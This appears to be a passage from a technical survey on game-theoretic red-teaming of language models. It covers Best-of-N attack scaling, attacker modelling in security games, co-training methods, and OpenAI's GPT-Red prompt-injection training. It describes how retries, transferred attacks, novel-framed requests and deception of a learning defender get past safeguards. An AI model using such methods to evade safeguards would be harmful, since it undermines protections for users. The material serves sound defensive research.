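*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how retries affect attack success on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The experiments used two judges, and three attack methods against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. With 1,000 attempts per request, the attackers succeeded on 72% to 100% of the requests, depending on the combination of attack method, model and judge.

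Success grows more slowly than in the two-check game because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. The attacker succeeds on the easy ones almost immediately but may need hundreds of attempts for the rest. Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a Beta distribution over success probabilities. The share of requests still unanswered then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller if more requests are nearly impossible.

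In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and the average chance of success on the first attempt is 9%. Their formula gives a 41% chance of success within 10 attempts, 74% within 100 and 89% within 1,000. If every request had the same 9% chance on each attempt, the attacker's chance of success would be 61% within 10 attempts and nearly 100% within 100.

A test with one attempt per request can also rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method led on the first attempt but trailed another by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the first method had succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%, according to the same judge. Developers don't need to run every test that long. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler extrapolation.

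The judge's errors matter more as attempts accumulate. If a judge wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, an attacker who never gets a harmful answer will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. In this experiment, each attempt also used a newly generated attack, so the results reflect both the randomness of the model's answers and the variety of the prompts.

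*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that attack success grew faster with repeated queries when people had already refined the attacks. In a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules, and about 62,000 succeeded. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks against 19 models. The models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the 44 target behaviours with one query, and most models did so on close to 100% with ten. Attackers who share what works can therefore need far fewer tries than attackers who develop their own attacks.

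### Rotating between models

A service might send each request to a randomly chosen model so that attackers can't tailor a prompt to one of them. This works only if the models have different weaknesses. In the competition, attacks often transferred between models, especially those from the same developer, and attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the others. If every attack that beats a strong model also beats a weak one, choosing randomly between the two can't be safer than always using the strong model.

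Even models with completely different weaknesses would give limited protection against retries. If a prompt always works on one of five models and never on the others, its chance of success is 20% on one try but 89% over ten. Kim and colleagues' proposal to allocate tasks among several models would have the same problem wherever an attacker could easily resubmit a task.

Their proposal to audit training data at random is more promising in this respect, because a contributor who loses access after one failed audit can't keep submitting corrupted data until some gets through, unless they can easily get a new identity.

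## Quantal response and robust strategies: when the attacker model is wrong

A developer that sets c just above 1/2 in the two-check game relies on a description of the attacker that can be wrong about what attackers want, how reliably they pick their best option, or which attacks they could make. An, Kiekintveld and Jiang raise the same questions about security games in general in *Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security*: how to determine the payoffs, whether the players are rational, and whether they know all the possible actions.

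The three errors need different remedies. If the list of attacks is incomplete, the choice of c may not matter, since the missing attack may get past both checks. A later section covers unlisted attacks. This section assumes that the list is complete but the developer has misjudged the attacker's aims or skill.

### Attackers with other aims

Setting c just above 1/2 keeps the loss near 0.5 only because an attacker who values both families equally then sends B. An attacker who wants to do the most damage sends only A, because 3(1 − c) is greater than c, and the developer loses about 1.5. Both attackers choose perfectly, so the difference in loss comes entirely from their aims.

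A developer that can put probabilities on the possible aims can plan for the mixture. Tambe, Jain and colleagues, in *Game Theory for Security*, describe this as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the leader doesn't know which type of follower it faces but knows how likely each type is. Suppose a share p of attackers want the most damage and the rest value both families equally. For c between 1/2 and 3/4, the first group sends A and the second sends B, so the average loss is

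3p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c.

If p is below 1/4, this loss rises with c, so the developer should stay just above 1/2. If p is above 1/4, the loss falls as c rises, so the developer should move all the way to the security strategy, c = 3/4. A developer that estimates p at 0.2 when it is really 0.5 will lose about 1.0 per attack instead of 0.75. An and colleagues report that strategies computed as if the payoffs were known exactly are "very brittle" when the payoffs are uncertain.

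### Quantal response

Even an attacker whose aims the developer knows may choose badly. *Quantal response*, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced into game theory in 1995, is a model of noisy choice in which better options are likelier but none is certain. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, use its logit form. The attacker picks option i with probability

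q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_k exp(λU_k),

where U_i is the attacker's expected payoff from option i and λ is its *precision*. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. With λ = 4, an option that is worth 0.1 more than another is about 1.5 times as likely, and one that is worth 1 more is about 55 times as likely. The size of λ depends on the units, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

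In the two-check game, an attacker who values both families equally sends A with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ(2c − 1))). At c = 1/2 the families are equally attractive, so a noisy attacker sends each half the time, whatever the value of λ. The developer's expected loss is then 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0, twice what the strong Stackelberg equilibrium predicts. Against an attacker with λ = 4, the developer's best c is about 0.69, which reduces the share of A attacks to 18% and the expected loss to about 0.73.

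| Attacker's precision λ | Best c | Loss at the best c | Loss at c = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Perfect | just above 0.5 | about 0.50 | 0.51 |

A higher c works against a fairly precise attacker because it makes A clearly the worse choice, so even a careless attacker usually avoids it. The service cannot steer an attacker who chooses at random, so it should check for the more damaging family every time.

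The security strategy loses 0.75 in every row. Knowing that λ is exactly 4 would therefore reduce the developer's loss by less than 0.02 per attack. A precise model of the attacker is much more valuable when the attacker is nearly perfect or nearly random.

### Experiments with human players

Milind Tambe's group, which built the patrol systems, tested whether people behave like the perfect attackers that ARMOR assumes, using a computer game based on the eight terminals at the Los Angeles airport. The player chooses one of eight doors to open, three of which are guarded. Before choosing, the player sees each door's reward if it is unguarded and its penalty if it is guarded. In most experiments, the player also sees the exact probability of a guard at each door. The points convert into small amounts of money.

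Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, ran an early version with 218 people and 2,960 games. They compared several strategies, including:

- DOBSS, the algorithm behind ARMOR, which computes the strong Stackelberg equilibrium
- COBRA, which assumes the attacker may choose any option within a fixed margin of the best and prepares for whichever of those is worst for the defender
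- the maximin strategy

With one set of payoffs, and with players able to see the guard probabilities, DOBSS was predicted to earn the defender 0.39 but earned −2.19. Only 12.5% of players chose a door as good for the defender as predicted. A version of COBRA, which also assumed that people lean towards believing the guards are evenly spread, earned −0.33. Even maximin would have done better than DOBSS, since its expected payoff to the defender was at least −1.63 whichever door a player chose.

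The size of the problem depended on the payoffs. With another set, in which players' mistakes harmed the defender less, DOBSS significantly beat the other strategies in the main comparison when players could see the probabilities. With a zero-sum set, DOBSS and maximin were identical, and mistakes could only help the defender. So assuming the attacker is perfectly rational is dangerous mainly in general-sum games, where an option that is slightly worse for the attacker can be much worse for the defender.

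Yang and colleagues then tested ten strategies on seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 online workers playing each game. Three were designed for a quantal-response attacker. All three significantly beat maximin on all seven sets, DOBSS on six and COBRA on five. COBRA's fixed margin was a weakness. In one game it left a door almost unguarded because the attacker could gain only 1 there but lose 10. About 10% of players opened it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time one succeeded.

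Maximin had the lowest average result of the three alternatives in several games, but it generally had the best worst case and the narrowest spread. A defender that must withstand its worst case might reasonably prefer it.

### Modelling mistakes or limiting their cost

Two other papers from the same group reached opposite conclusions about whether modelling the attacker is worthwhile. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues argued for limiting the defender's losses from the attacker's mistakes without predicting those mistakes. Their strategy, MATCH, requires that if the attacker departs from its best option, the defender's extra loss is at most a chosen multiple m of what the attacker gives up.

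In the two-check game, an attacker who values both families equally gives up 2c − 1 by sending A instead of B, and the developer loses an extra 3 − 4c. With m = 1, MATCH requires 3 − 4c ≤ 2c − 1, so c = 2/3. If m is zero, c rises to 3/4, which is the security strategy. As m grows, c falls towards 1/2, the strong Stackelberg strategy. At c = 2/3, the developer loses 0.74 against the attacker with λ = 4, which is close to the optimum of 0.73 and doesn't require the developer to estimate λ.

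The experiment covered 363 online workers and 104 sets of payoffs. On the 100 new sets, MATCH with m = 1 significantly beat the quantal response strategy on 42 and lost on 6. The players' choices departed significantly from the quantal response prediction in 83 of them. Pita and colleagues then re-estimated λ for 15 of the sets where MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value that fitted one game could be badly wrong for another. Even with the new estimates, MATCH won on 8 of the 15 and lost on none.

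Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered with a better model. They kept the quantal response formula but replaced the expected payoff with a *subjective utility*, a weighted sum of the three numbers the player sees:

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty).

The weights come from the choices of 33 earlier players, and penalties are negative numbers. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points deters a player as much as cutting the reward by about 2.7 points. Players seem to have used a rough rule instead of multiplying probabilities by payoffs. The new model fitted players' choices in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for the standard model. The standard model fitted 17% in Pita and colleagues' own test.

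The table gives the number of payoff sets on which the first strategy did significantly better, neither did, or it did significantly worse.

| Comparison | Players | Better / neither / worse |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH against standard quantal response | Online workers | 42 / 52 / 6 |
| Subjective utility against MATCH | Online workers | 13 / 8 / 1 |
| Subjective utility against MATCH | 27 intelligence experts | 6 / 13 / 3 |
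| Subjective utility against DOBSS | 27 intelligence experts | 19 / 3 / 0 |
| Subjective utility against MATCH, 24 doors | Online workers | 8 / 11 / 3 |
| The same, with re-estimated weights | Online workers | 11 / 10 / 1 |

The experts were serving or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, so they were more precise but still far from perfect. Payoffs went up to 10 points, so a λ of 0.77 is equivalent to about 7.7 in the two-check game, where a success is worth 1.

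These counts exaggerate how often the choice of strategy matters, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately picked payoffs for which the strategies differed. MATCH also improved when they gave it the subjective utility and tuned its multiple. It then lost to the modelling strategy on only 5 of the 22 sets and won on 3. The advantage of modelling was smallest where the weights came from a different population or a different size of game, and a developer usually knows even less than that about its future attackers.

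Unlike people who attack language models, the players knew the exact chance of a guard at each door and had only one try. Someone who can send hundreds of prompts doesn't need to choose well at first, because failures show which options to drop. Retries can therefore make a careless attacker behave like a much more precise one.

The Coast Guard's PROTECT system uses a quantal response model whose form came from experiments, but there were no records of attacks from which to estimate λ. Coast Guard experts ruled out both a random attacker and a perfect one, and the developers chose λ = 1.5 because it gave the best average result between 0.5 and 4. They also modeled the port of Boston as a zero-sum game, in which planning for a perfect attacker gives the best worst-case result. PROTECT therefore gives up part of that guarantee to do better against attackers who make mistakes.

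### A penalised attacker is a quantal responder

Co-training produces noisy attackers too, because AdvGame and several other methods penalise the attacker for drifting from its reference model. Let r_A(x) be the average reward that prompt x earns against the current defender. The attacker then maximises

Σ_x ρ(x) r_A(x) − β Σ_x ρ(x) log(ρ(x)/ρ_ref(x)).

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the reference model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best attacker follows in three steps:

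1. Adding a little probability to prompt x changes the objective at the rate r_A(x) − β log(ρ(x)/ρ_ref(x)) − β.
2. At the optimum this rate is the same for every prompt. Otherwise the attacker could gain by moving probability from a prompt with a lower rate to one with a higher rate.
3. So r_A(x) − β log(ρ(x)/ρ_ref(x)) is a constant, and ρ(x) = ρ_ref(x) exp(r_A(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

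This is a logit quantal response with λ = 1/β, except that each prompt is weighted by its probability under the reference model instead of equally. AdvGame penalises both players, so its equilibrium is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each side responds noisily to the other, rather than a Nash equilibrium of the judge's rewards alone.

Suppose one prompt always works and earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference model would write the winning prompt with probability 10⁻¹². At β = 0.1, the penalised attacker multiplies that probability by only e¹⁰, so it sends the prompt with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸. The defender would hardly ever see it. At β = 0.02, the multiplier is e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, and the attacker sends almost nothing else. The attacker sends the winning prompt half the time at β ≈ 0.036.

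A probability of 10⁻¹² is ordinary for a single prompt. A sequence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about that probability if the reference model gives each token a one-in-four chance. But the defender can learn about a trick from any of its wordings. If a million equally likely wordings use the trick, their total probability is 10⁻⁶, and at β = 0.1 the attacker uses one of them in about 2% of its prompts.

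The attacker is much less likely to produce strings of unrelated tokens. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of one in 10,000, the string's probability is 10⁻⁸⁰, and the attacker would favour it only if β were below about 0.005. This is consistent with AdvGame's weak results against GCG's unreadable strings.

A smaller penalty doesn't solve the problem by itself. Without any penalty, as in MAGIC, the optimal attacker is a perfect best responder, but training still has to find the winning prompt. A run that drew ten million prompts from the reference model would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing it. Training can reach it through a series of similar prompts that earn partial rewards, if such prompts exist. The penalty also helps keep the attacker's prompts readable and varied.

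In the two-check game, suppose an attacker values both families equally and trains with β = 0.25, but its reference model writes A attacks only 1% of the time. The service mixes its checks at equilibrium only if the attacker sends A a quarter of the time. Because the reference model so rarely writes A attacks, the attacker reaches that rate only when A is almost unguarded, at c ≈ 0.06. The developer's loss in training is 0.75, exactly as in the zero-sum game, so the developer sees no sign of a problem. But an outside attacker without this bias against A will send only A, and the developer will lose about 2.8 per attack.

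The equilibrium of penalised co-training therefore protects against attacks that the reference model is already likely to write. ARMOR had the reverse problem, since DOBSS assumed a perfect attacker but was used against people who made mistakes. A co-trained defender is trained against an attacker with particular tendencies and may face attackers with different ones. Developers can test for this weakness by training new attackers against the finished defender, starting from several reference models and using several values of β.

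### What protection against a wrong model costs

The simplest protection is to specify a set of possible attackers and choose the strategy with the best worst case over that set. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites work that does this when the leader knows the follower's payoffs only to within an interval. If the developer is sure that no attacker values an A success more than twice as much as a B success, it can set c just above 2/3. Every such attacker then sends B, and the loss is 0.67. If some attackers might value an A success at least three times as much as a B success, the security strategy has the best worst case.

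| Strategy | Perfect attacker, values both equally | Attacker with λ = 4, values both equally | Perfect attacker, wants most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.51 (near strong Stackelberg) | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| c = 0.67 (MATCH, m = 1) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| c = 0.69 (best for λ = 4) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| c = 0.75 (security strategy) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A developer that chooses the security strategy loses 0.24 more per attack than at c = 0.51 if its original model of the attacker was right, and 0.72 less if the attacker wants the most damage. The extra loss is small in this game because there are only two families of attack. With thousands of families, preparing for the worst could mean spreading the defence over many attacks that nobody would attempt, or refusing a large share of legitimate requests.

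*Minimax regret* is less cautious. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best c for the actual attacker, and the developer minimises the largest regret over the declared set. The best possible loss is 0.5 against the perfect attacker who values both families equally and 0.75 against the one who wants the most damage. The developer's regrets against them, c − 0.5 and 3(1 − c) − 0.75, are equal at c = 0.6875, where both are about 0.19. The security strategy has a regret of 0.25 against the first attacker and zero against the second.

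The result depends heavily on which attackers are in the set. If the developer adds an attacker who chooses at random, the best reply to that attacker is c = 1, and the regret against it is 1 − c. The minimax regret strategy then moves to c = 0.75, even if the random attacker is very unlikely to appear. For a language model, calculating these regrets would also require training a separate defender against each attacker.

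A developer can instead allow for every attacker within some distance of the expected one. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for a different problem, errors in the preference data used to train language models. In Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization, the paper's framework, the leader is the language model and the follower is a worst-case distribution of preferences. The model's regret is at most proportional to ε as long as the distribution shifts by a *Wasserstein distance* of at most ε. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves.

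Such a bound would cover attackers who differ slightly from the training attacker. Suppose an unfamiliar trick lies at distance 5 from the usual prompts and ε is 0.05. An attacker who uses the trick in 1% of attempts is just inside the limit, because 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, while one who uses it every time is far outside. Attackers tend to repeat what works, so a small ε would exclude the people the developer most needs to stop. A large ε would include them, but the bound on regret would grow in proportion. Xu and colleagues report strong results from only 2,000 human-labelled preferences, about a thirtieth of the usual number. Those results are evidence that the method uses data efficiently, but they don't test resistance to attack.

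### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

A defender can try to learn what attackers want by watching them, but an attacker who knows this may behave as if it wanted something else. Gan and colleagues illustrate this with a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas. The ranger gets 1 for catching a poacher in area 1, 0.99 for catching one in area 2, and −1 for missing one. A type A poacher gains 3 from success in area 1 and 1/3 from success in area 2. A type B poacher gains 1 from success in either area. Both types lose 1 if caught, and they are equally common.

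If the ranger knows the poacher is type A, the ranger's best commitment is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 in either area and attacks area 1 because ties are broken in the ranger's favour, so the ranger gets 0.5. If the ranger knows the poacher is type B, the best commitment is an even split, and the ranger gets 0. If a type A poacher behaves like type B throughout, the ranger learns the wrong type and splits the patrols evenly. The poacher then attacks area 1 and gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 instead of 0, while the ranger's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

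The ranger can remove the incentive by changing the response to type B. A patrol that favours area 1 very slightly makes a real type B attack area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005. A type A poacher posing as type B would also have to attack area 2, where its expected payoff is −1/3, so it does better by being honest. The ranger's average payoff is then 0.2475, compared with 0 when the deception succeeds. The favourable tie-break, which usually helps the leader, made the deception profitable.

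Other games have no such easy solution. Gan and colleagues give an example in which a leader that ignores deception can lose almost everything, and prove that even approximating the best policy is computationally hard in general. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats the choice of deception as an optimisation problem for the follower, who may mislead a leader that learns from the follower's choices or directly from the follower's payoffs.

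Gan and colleagues' poacher has to keep pretending even after the ranger commits, whereas someone who attacks a released model can stop. Suppose a developer in the two-check game runs a trial at c = 0.6 to learn what attackers want. An attacker who wants the most damage would normally send A and expect 1.2 per attempt. If it sends B instead, for 0.6, the developer concludes that it values both families equally and releases the service at c = 0.51. The attacker then switches to A and does 1.47 of damage per attempt, compared with 0.75 under the security strategy. The attacker gives up 0.6 on each disguised attempt and gains 0.72 on each later one, so the deception is worthwhile even if it makes slightly fewer attempts after the release than before it.

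A co-trained attacker that earns its reward separately in each exchange gains nothing from this sacrifice, so training won't prepare a defender for it. One outsider among thousands would struggle to change what the developer learns from its logs, although an organised group might manage it. The developer can limit the danger by using logs only to add protection, so that it doesn't stop checking for A attacks when few appear. This kind of deception can't affect the security strategy, because that strategy doesn't depend on the attacker's aims.

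## Approximate equilibria reached by training against populations

We can solve for the security strategy in the two-check game with a few lines of algebra. Nobody can do this for a language model, so developers have to look for a good strategy by training, which may never converge. Liu and colleagues, for example, prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium is safe, but not that Self-RedTeam reaches one.

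### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. This is the two-check game with equally harmful families, where the defender wants to match the attacker's choice. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2, and the game's value is 0.

Let p be the defender's probability of heads and q the attacker's. The defender's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so gradient training raises p when q is above 1/2 and lowers q when p is above 1/2. With a step size of 0.25, the defender adds q − 0.5 to p, and then the attacker subtracts the new p − 0.5 from q. Starting from p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, they go round in a circle:

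| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's p | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Attacker's q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Round 7 is the same as round 1. A defender released at p = 0.7 has an exploitability of 0.4, because an attacker who always shows tails wins 0.4 per game on average. But p averages exactly 0.5 over the cycle, and a defender that plays the average can't be exploited.

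If both players update simultaneously, each reacting to the other's previous probability, the swings grow until p and q both range from 0 to 1. The defender's exploitability then reaches 1 at the extremes, although p and q still average 0.5.

To play a language model's average strategy, a developer would pick one of its saved checkpoints at random for each conversation. AdvGame instead averages the checkpoints' weights, which produces a single new model that may not behave like a mixture of the old ones. If the developer releases only the last checkpoint, the model's behavior depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

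### Local minimax points

Some training runs settle, but not necessarily at a Nash equilibrium. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) identifies the points where these runs can settle if the attacker learns much faster than the defender.

Let L(d, a) be the defender's loss when the defender has weights d and the attacker has weights a. At a Nash equilibrium, d* is the best choice against a fixed a*. In a *local minimax point*, the attacker may respond when the defender moves, but only by a small amount. Formally, (d*, a*) is a local minimax point if there is a function h(δ) that shrinks to zero with δ such that, for every small enough δ and all d and a within δ of d* and a*,

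L(d*, a) ≤ L(d*, a*) ≤ max L(d, a′),

where the maximum is over attackers a′ within h(δ) of a*. It is a local version of the zero-sum Stackelberg solution.

One of the paper's examples is L = −d² + 5da − a², where d and a are single numbers. The point (0, 0) isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if a stays at 0 the loss is −d², and the defender can lower it by moving in either direction. But if the attacker can respond, its best choice is a = 2.5d, which makes the loss 5.25d². Any move by the defender then raises the loss, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

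With very small steps, training converges to (0, 0) if the attacker's steps are larger than the defender's, and spirals away if they are smaller. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the attacker's steps become much larger than the defender's, the stable resting points of gradient training are exactly the local minimax points, apart from certain degenerate cases. Matching pennies is one of these cases, and larger attacker steps would not stop training from cycling.

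Every local Nash equilibrium (also called a local saddle point) is a local minimax point, and *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) identifies it as a special "uniform" kind. Neither is guaranteed to exist. A global minimax point exists whenever the loss is continuous and the weights are bounded, but gradient training may not stay there. In the two-check game, the worst-case loss is the larger of 3(1 − c) and c, which is lowest at c = 3/4. Training raises c against an attacker that currently sends only A and lowers it against one that sends only B, so c will keep moving away from 3/4 unless the service trains against both.

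A local minimax point also gives only weak safety. Small changes to the attacker's weights won't produce a better attack, but an attacker with quite different weights might find one. For example, if the training attacker has settled on role-play, the defender may have no protection against requests split over several messages.

Training the attacker for longer between the defender's updates helps only if the attacker gets close to a best response. Jin and colleagues study a defender that takes gradient steps against an attacker who is always within ε of the best response. The defender approaches a point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat, but their bound on the remaining slope includes a term proportional to ε that further training of the defender can't remove. The worst-case loss can also still be high at that point.

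### How often to switch sides

Most co-training systems train the attacker and defender in turns, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much the length of each turn matters. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains each model for ten steps before switching. They compared this with switching after every step, which is close to simultaneous training, although one model is still frozen while the other learns. They also tried starting with an untrained attacker, and adding the rewards before normalising them instead of normalising each one first. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of attack success against the Qwen2.5-7B defender over three runs.

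| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, ten steps per turn | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| One step per turn | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| Untrained attacker at the start | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |

Longer turns did slightly better on average, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. A head start for the attacker seems to matter more, though three runs are too few to be sure when one of the standard deviations is 17 points. Attacker size also mattered. In a single run of each, a defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker failed on 21.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 31.7% for one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker. It was also more cautious, complying with 88.8% of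 disguised benign prompts instead of 95.6%.

Rewards in these runs levelled off after about 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the defender from the start of this plateau, because further training risked fitting it to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. When they separately trained attackers against a fixed GPT-4.1, the attackers nearly always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording produced some new settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but the underlying trick stayed the same and attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. Keeping the randomness of the wording stable instead barely changed success or variety. A plateau can therefore mean that the attacker has stopped finding new strategies, even though the defender still has weaknesses.

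### Double oracle and response oracles

The *double oracle* method deals with cycling by keeping every strategy found so far. An *oracle* here is any procedure that returns a best response. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side.
2. Solve the small game that allows only those strategies, which gives each side a mixed strategy.
3. For each side, find a best response to the other side's mixed strategy, out of all possible strategies.
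4. If either best response improves on the small game's result, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the zero-sum two-check game with the extra family C, which does 0.5 damage and has its own check, the loss is 0 if the method starts with only the A check and the A attack. The attacker's best response to the A check is B, which raises the loss to 1. The service's best response to B is the B check. With both checks and both attacks in the small game, the solution is c = 3/4 and q = 1/4, with a loss of 0.75. A C attack would do only 0.5 damage, and the C check would increase the service's loss to 1.5, so the method stops, having solved the whole game without adding C.

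In a finite game with exact oracles, the method must stop, because each round adds a new strategy. When it stops, no strategy in the full game improves on either side's mixture, so the two mixtures are a Nash equilibrium. In the worst case, it must add every strategy first.

Imperfect oracles weaken the guarantee by a known amount. Suppose the method stops with a loss of u in the small game, and the attacker's oracle always comes within ε_A of the best attack. Then no attack can cause a loss above u + ε_A. If the defender's oracle comes within ε_D of the best defence, no defender can get its loss below u − ε_D against the attacker's mixture, so the loss at the true equilibrium is at least u − ε_D. The defender's exploitability is therefore at most ε_A + ε_D.

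Nobody knows ε_A for a trained attacker. If the two-check example started with the B check and the B attack, and the attacker's oracle failed to find A, the method would stop immediately and report a loss of 0. The real loss against an A attack would be 3, and the exploitability would be 2.25.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) adapts the double oracle method to games with too many strategies to list. Each strategy is a trained model, and reinforcement learning approximates the best response that an oracle would supply. The developer plays every attacker against every defender, records the average results in a table, and solves the table as a small game, which gives a mixture of models for each side. The developer then trains a new attacker against defenders drawn from their mixture and a new defender against attackers drawn from theirs, and adds both to the table as a new row and column.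 Starting from one attacker and one defender, 15 rounds produce 16 models on each side and 256 match-ups.

The guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the newest model. In the two-check example, the last defence added checks only for B and would lose 3 to an A attack if the service used it alone. A developer that wants the guarantee has to keep the old defenders in service and choose among them at random. This is expensive and helps little against attackers who can retry.

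### The Red Teaming Game

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses PSRO to train language models against each other. Ma, Yang and colleagues describe their work as the first game-theoretic treatment of red-teaming language models. In their Red Teaming Game, the attacker and defender talk for three rounds. The first prompt comes from a human-written dataset and the attacker writes the next two. A toxicity model scores each reply, with positive scores for harmful ones. The attacker receives this score and the defender receives its negative. The attacker also receives a bonus for attacks that differ in meaning from earlier ones.

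Both sides were 3-billion-parameter models. Over 15 rounds, measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. Ma and colleagues define exploitability as the sum of what each side could gain by switching to its best response. Nobody can compute an exact best response to a language model, so the true figures are probably higher. Attack success on the human-written opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%, but about 10% of attacks in the later rounds of conversation still succeeded at the end.

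Their most useful comparison is with models trained against a single fixed opponent:

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against that attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | That defender | +10.02 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |

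Each specialist beat the opponent it had trained against but lost heavily to an opponent from the population. The defender in the second row would have looked safe in any test that reused its training opponent.

Ma and colleagues also prove that their method converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof requires the weight of the variety bonus to shrink to zero and the training step to return increasingly accurate best responses. Reinforcement learning on a language model does not guarantee such responses. The toxicity model was also used both to train and to grade the players, so a toxic reply it missed would have counted as safe in both.

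### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies the idea of a varied set of opponents on a much larger scale, but without solving a table of match-ups. It concentrates on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues describe one pass through the training loop:

1. The system picks a task, a set of files and one defender from the collection.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, such as a search result or the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data.
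3. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees how the defender responded, sometimes with the probabilities of the defender's words, and revises the attack within a limited number of tries.
4. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks give it a reward of zero if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach.
5. The defender carries on with its task from the point where the attack appears.
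6. The attacker earns a reward if its goal was achieved, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both.

The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric, so the game is general-sum, as in the earlier example of an agent that halts at a suspicious email. Some tasks are closer to zero-sum, such as the jailbreak tasks, where the attacker tries to raise a harm score and the defender tries to lower it.

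Letting the attacker revise its drafts in step 3 makes it much stronger. In a test, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it revised one attack over a series of queries than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented.

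Smaller experiments explain some of these choices. With a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Training only the attacker made it better against its own target but worse against unfamiliar models. Defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when trained against a learning attacker rather than a frozen one.

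### What the checkpoint comparison shows

Wallace and colleagues don't prove that training reaches any equilibrium. The closest evidence is a grid of matchups between attackers and defenders from different stages of one training run, on a task where the attacker tries to make the defender disobey higher-priority instructions. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

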